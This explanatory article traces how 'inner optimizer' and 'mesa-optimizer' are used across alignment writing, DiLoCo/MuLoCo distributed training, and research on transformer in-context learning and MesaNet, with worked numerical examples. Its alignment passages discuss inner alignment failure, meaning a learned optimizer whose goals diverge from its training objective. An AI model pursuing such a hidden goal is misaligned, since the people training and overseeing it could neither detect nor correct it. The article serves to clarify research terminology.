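"Inner" is less misleading in "inner alignment failure" than in "inner optimizer", because a problem inside a system doesn't sound like a creature inside a network. The term also doesn't contain "optimizer", so it is easier to apply to systems that don't search. Mikulik called it "basically the right term" for a mismatch between a system's goals and its training objective. When Barnett first proposed the game with keys and chests, Mikulik thought an agent that kept collecting keys would demonstrate an inner alignment failure well, even if its policy was too simple for the agent to count as a mesa-optimizer.

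## What does "inner optimizer" mean in later writing?

"Inner optimizer" now has two main meanings. People who write about AI alignment still use it as an informal synonym for "mesa-optimizer", while engineers who train large language models use it for an update rule they choose themselves. "Mesa-optimizer" has also gained a second meaning among researchers who study how transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, learn from the text they are given.

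### A synonym that survived

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a LessWrong post of August 2022, has a section headed "compression argument for inner optimizers", which quotes a passage from the 2019 paper that mentions only mesa-optimizers. The argument is that a difficult task may need a complicated policy, but training tends to favor simple algorithms, and instructions for finding a good policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. The post objects that gradient descent doesn't select for the shortest program. It works with a fixed amount of computation and memory, and search uses up both, so it may well produce a set of rules of thumb instead.

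The two names are synonyms in the post's heading, but "inner" has a broader meaning elsewhere in the post. The conclusion applies only to "inner search" and leaves open other kinds of "inner optimization", such as a controller that works like a thermostat. In the comments, the post's author warned people "not to reason about inner optimizers the way they would about search algorithms". That advice makes no sense under the 2019 definition, which requires an optimizer to search. It fits Demski's broader 2021 proposal much better.

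*Inner Alignment*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, introduces "mesa- (or inner or learned) optimizers" and explains "mesa" as Greek for inner, within or inside, so its readers would take "inner optimizer" as a translation of "mesa-optimizer". The chapter also repeats the 2019 warning about subagents and instead describes a mesa-optimizer as "an optimizer that is optimized by an optimizer".

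The old wording was still in use in 2026. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a way to detect "mesa-optimizers" and, in the same sentence, to identify "undesirable inner optimization". *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* puts "inner optimizer" in quotation marks and attributes this sense to Yudkowsky's coworkers at MIRI.

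The misreading that Hubinger blamed on "inner optimizer" has also persisted under the name "mesa-optimizer". *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) treats "cognitive subagents" and "mesa-optimizers" as the same thing and compares them to organs that have to cooperate within a body. *Against Coercion* (2026), which discusses alignment as a kind of social contract, defines a mesa-optimizer as "an algorithmic subsystem generated during training" and cites Hubinger and colleagues, although their paper warns against reading the term as a subsystem. The definition also has the subsystem searching "a parameter space", which gradient descent normally does in the 2019 account.

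Other recent writers get the meaning right. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the name to a model that searches for good answers instead of memorizing them. It adds that training by gradient descent could produce an inner optimizer in any flexible model, even a model that only learns to predict the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, describes learned models that "become internal optimizers". That phrase is very close to the one Hubinger gave up, but here it clearly refers to the whole model.

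A handful of texts can't show how common the mistake is, so Hubinger may still be right that "mesa-optimizer" causes less confusion, though it hasn't ended the confusion. Either name can have either meaning, so readers have to check a writer's definition to know which meaning the writer intends.

### The inner loop in DiLoCo

Outside alignment, an inner optimizer is usually part of the training program. Training a large language model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange information after every step, so they need very fast connections. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method for training one model on several clusters of chips with poor connections between them. It uses two nested loops, and one round goes like this:

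1. Each cluster, or "worker", receives a copy of the model's current parameters and has its own share of the training data.
2. Each worker trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The rule it uses to update the copy is the inner optimizer.
3. Each worker subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with. The average of these differences across workers is called the outer gradient.
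4. A second rule, the outer optimizer, uses the outer gradient to update the shared parameters, which the workers then copy for the next round.

To show the arithmetic, suppose a model has a single parameter, *x*, which starts at 10. There are two workers, and both loops use plain gradient descent. Each worker takes two inner steps, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope of that worker's loss.

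| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | *x*²/2 | (*x* − 4)²/2 |
| Slope of the loss | *x* | *x* − 4 |
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| After one inner step | 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 | 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4 |
| After two inner steps | 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 8.1 | 9.4 − 0.1 × 5.4 = 8.86 |
| Start minus end | 1.9 | 1.14 |

The outer gradient is the average of 1.9 and 1.14, which is 1.52. With an outer rate of 0.7, the shared value becomes 10 − 0.7 × 1.52 = 8.936. The two copies average 8.48, so the outer step goes 70% of the way from the old value to that average. Worker A's data pulls *x* towards 0 and worker B's pulls it towards 4, while the average of the two losses is lowest at 2. Each round moves *x* 13.3% of the remaining distance to 2.

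DiLoCo itself uses more elaborate rules. Its inner optimizer is AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Its outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Douillard and colleagues chose the outer rule after trying several. Plain gradient descent, the rule in the example above, did poorly. In their main experiment, eight workers took 500 inner steps per round for 128 rounds. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model scored 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a model trained with the same amount of computation but with communication after every step.

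DiLoCo's inner optimizer can be swapped. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer rule that evens out the size of an update across directions in parameter space. They write that changing Muon back to AdamW in a single equation recovers DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues (2025) had shown that DiLoCo gets worse as more workers join, and Thérien and colleagues suspected that the inner optimizer was partly responsible.

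To test this, they resumed training a 416-million-parameter model from saved checkpoints, with between 2 and 16 workers, and compared the averaged update with a single worker's update. Muon's averaged updates were closer in direction to the single worker's at every number of workers, probably because its steps vary less in size, so no worker's update dominates the average. MuLoCo also reached a lower loss than DiLoCo at every model size they tested with both methods tuned, from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters.

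This is a different kind of thing from a mesa-optimizer. Thérien and colleagues chose their inner optimizer, whereas a mesa-optimizer would arise through training, and people might not notice it. AdamW and Muon are also used only during training and are not part of the finished model. Douillard and colleagues point out that a model trained with DiLoCo has the same size and speed in use as one trained in the ordinary way. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the inner and outer optimizers in DiLoCo together make up the base optimizer. Using both senses of "inner optimizer" could therefore be confusing, because a model trained with AdamW as its inner optimizer could itself become an inner optimizer in the earlier sense.

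"Outer optimizer" causes the same confusion. AdamW is an outer optimizer if the term means the training process, as Hubinger's critic proposed, but it is the inner optimizer in DiLoCo. Engineers use the two terms for the loop an algorithm runs in, not for its type. For example, Muon is an inner optimizer in one experiment, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tried a rough equivalent of it in the outer loop.

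### Mesa-optimizers inside transformers

"Mesa-optimization" has also changed in meaning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain in-context learning, the ability of some models to pick up a new task from examples in their input without changing their parameters.

They trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own randomly drawn rule, so the network had to infer the current rule from earlier items instead of memorizing a single rule. They hypothesized that the network does this by fitting a small temporary model to the sequence while processing it.

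A simplified case is the sequence 1, 2, 4, with a temporary model that predicts each item by multiplying the previous one by a number Φ. Its squared error so far is

(2 − Φ)²/2 + (4 − 2Φ)²/2.

If Φ starts at 0, the slope of this error is −10. One step of gradient descent at rate 0.1 raises Φ to 1, and the model predicts that 4 will be followed by another 4. Two more steps raise Φ to 1.5 and then 1.75. The best value is 2, which gives the correct next number, 8. In the actual experiments, the items were lists of numbers, so Φ was a matrix. All of this happens in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading, and Φ is gone when the sequence ends.

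Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out such a step. They then trained single-layer networks of this kind and found that they had learned almost exactly the step in the proof. Deeper networks repeated the step and also transformed the data from layer to layer, which made the fitting faster. There is also evidence, though less direct, that standard transformers do something similar. For example, simple decoders could read the next item from the network's activations more accurately in later layers and with longer sequences, as one would expect if the network were gradually improving a prediction.

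They call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer to stress that it was "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model", and describe their result as a concrete toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had discussed in theory. On the most important point they are right, since nobody programmed the fitting procedure into the network. In other ways their use of the term departs from the 2019 definition:

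- The mesa-optimizer is a mechanism that spans several layers, not the model taken as a whole. This matters little in such small networks, where the mechanism produces nearly everything the network outputs, but a large language model could contain a mechanism like this among many others.
- It searches over the parameters of a temporary model. The 2019 paper is mainly about systems that search over outputs, plans or policies.
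- It isn't clear that the objective is explicitly represented. In the single-layer construction, the layer applies the correction that would reduce the error, but never calculates the error itself.

It is also debatable whether one or a few steps of gradient descent count as search. In the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, its author accepted gradient descent as a central example of search, but would not call a program very "search-like" if it takes five steps and then acts. Another commenter understood search as general problem solving, and counted as search any method that can take in many different objectives and return something that scores well on the one it is given.

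The danger that led people to name mesa-optimizers is largely missing here too. The temporary model minimizes its error in predicting the sequence so far, and training minimizes the network's error in predicting sequences, so the two objectives are nearly the same. Nothing in the experiments resembles a system with plans of its own. But the experiments do show that ordinary training can produce an optimization algorithm nobody asked for, which was one of the claims the 2019 paper had to argue for. Von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed to find out what happens outside their controlled setting.

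The 2023 paper also proposes a "mesa-layer", which is designed to do the fitting in a single step. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a layer that is practical for training language models. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the layer would find the best Φ by keeping two running totals and dividing the first by the second. The first total is the sum of each item multiplied by its successor (1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10), and the second is the sum of the squares of the items that have a successor (1² + 2² = 5), so Φ is 2.

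In a real network the totals are matrices, and the layer gives old items less weight over time and includes a term that discourages extreme values. It replaces division with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a set of linear equations by improving an approximate answer step by step. It can stop when the answer is accurate enough, so some inputs get more computation than others. With no steps, it reduces to an existing layer called gated linear attention. In models with up to a billion parameters, the new layer predicted text better than the other recurrent networks in the comparison, though it needed more computation.

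By the 2023 paper's reasoning, "mesa" is now the wrong word, because the optimizer is inherent to the model. Programmers wrote both the solver and the error it minimizes, and training only determines what data the layer feeds into the problem. The 2019 paper's definition of an optimizer can still include designed-in optimization, since it covers TreeQN's built-in tree search. But MesaNet is a poor example of the problem that paper was about, because its designers know which optimizer it contains and what it is for. In the layer's name, "mesa" means little more than that some optimization happens inside the network.

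### Telling the senses apart

Readers can usually tell what a writer means by "inner optimizer" by checking whether programmers wrote the optimizer or training produced it, whether it is the whole model or a part, and whether it searches over weights or over outputs.

| Use of the term | Who or what produced it | Whole model or part | What it searches over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mesa-optimizer" in the 2019 paper, and "inner optimizer" as a synonym | Training | Whole model | Outputs, plans or policies |
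| Either name, read as a subagent | Training | Part of the model | Usually plans or actions |
| "Inner optimizer" in DiLoCo and MuLoCo | Programmers | Neither, as it belongs to the training program | The model's own weights |
| "Mesa-optimizer" in the 2023 transformer experiments | Training | Mechanism across several layers | Weights of a temporary model |
| The mesa layer in MesaNet | Programmers | One type of layer | Weights of a temporary model |

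The best starting point is who or what produced the optimizer, because this is often obvious. If a text names an algorithm such as AdamW or Muon, or says how many inner steps come between outer steps, programmers chose the optimizer. If the text is about a model that might pursue the wrong goal, the writer almost certainly means an optimizer that training found.

The search space is a less reliable guide to the term's meaning when the writer's definition is careless. *Against Coercion* describes its mesa-optimizer as searching a parameter space, which on its own would suggest something like AdamW. But that optimizer arises during training and has an objective its designers didn't specify, so the term must refer to the alignment concept, understood as a subsystem.

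When a text does mention weights, readers can tell the meanings apart by which weights change and when. DiLoCo's inner optimizer changes the language model's own weights and stops when training ends. The optimizers in the transformer experiments and in MesaNet don't change those weights. They fit a temporary model each time the network reads a new sequence, including after training.
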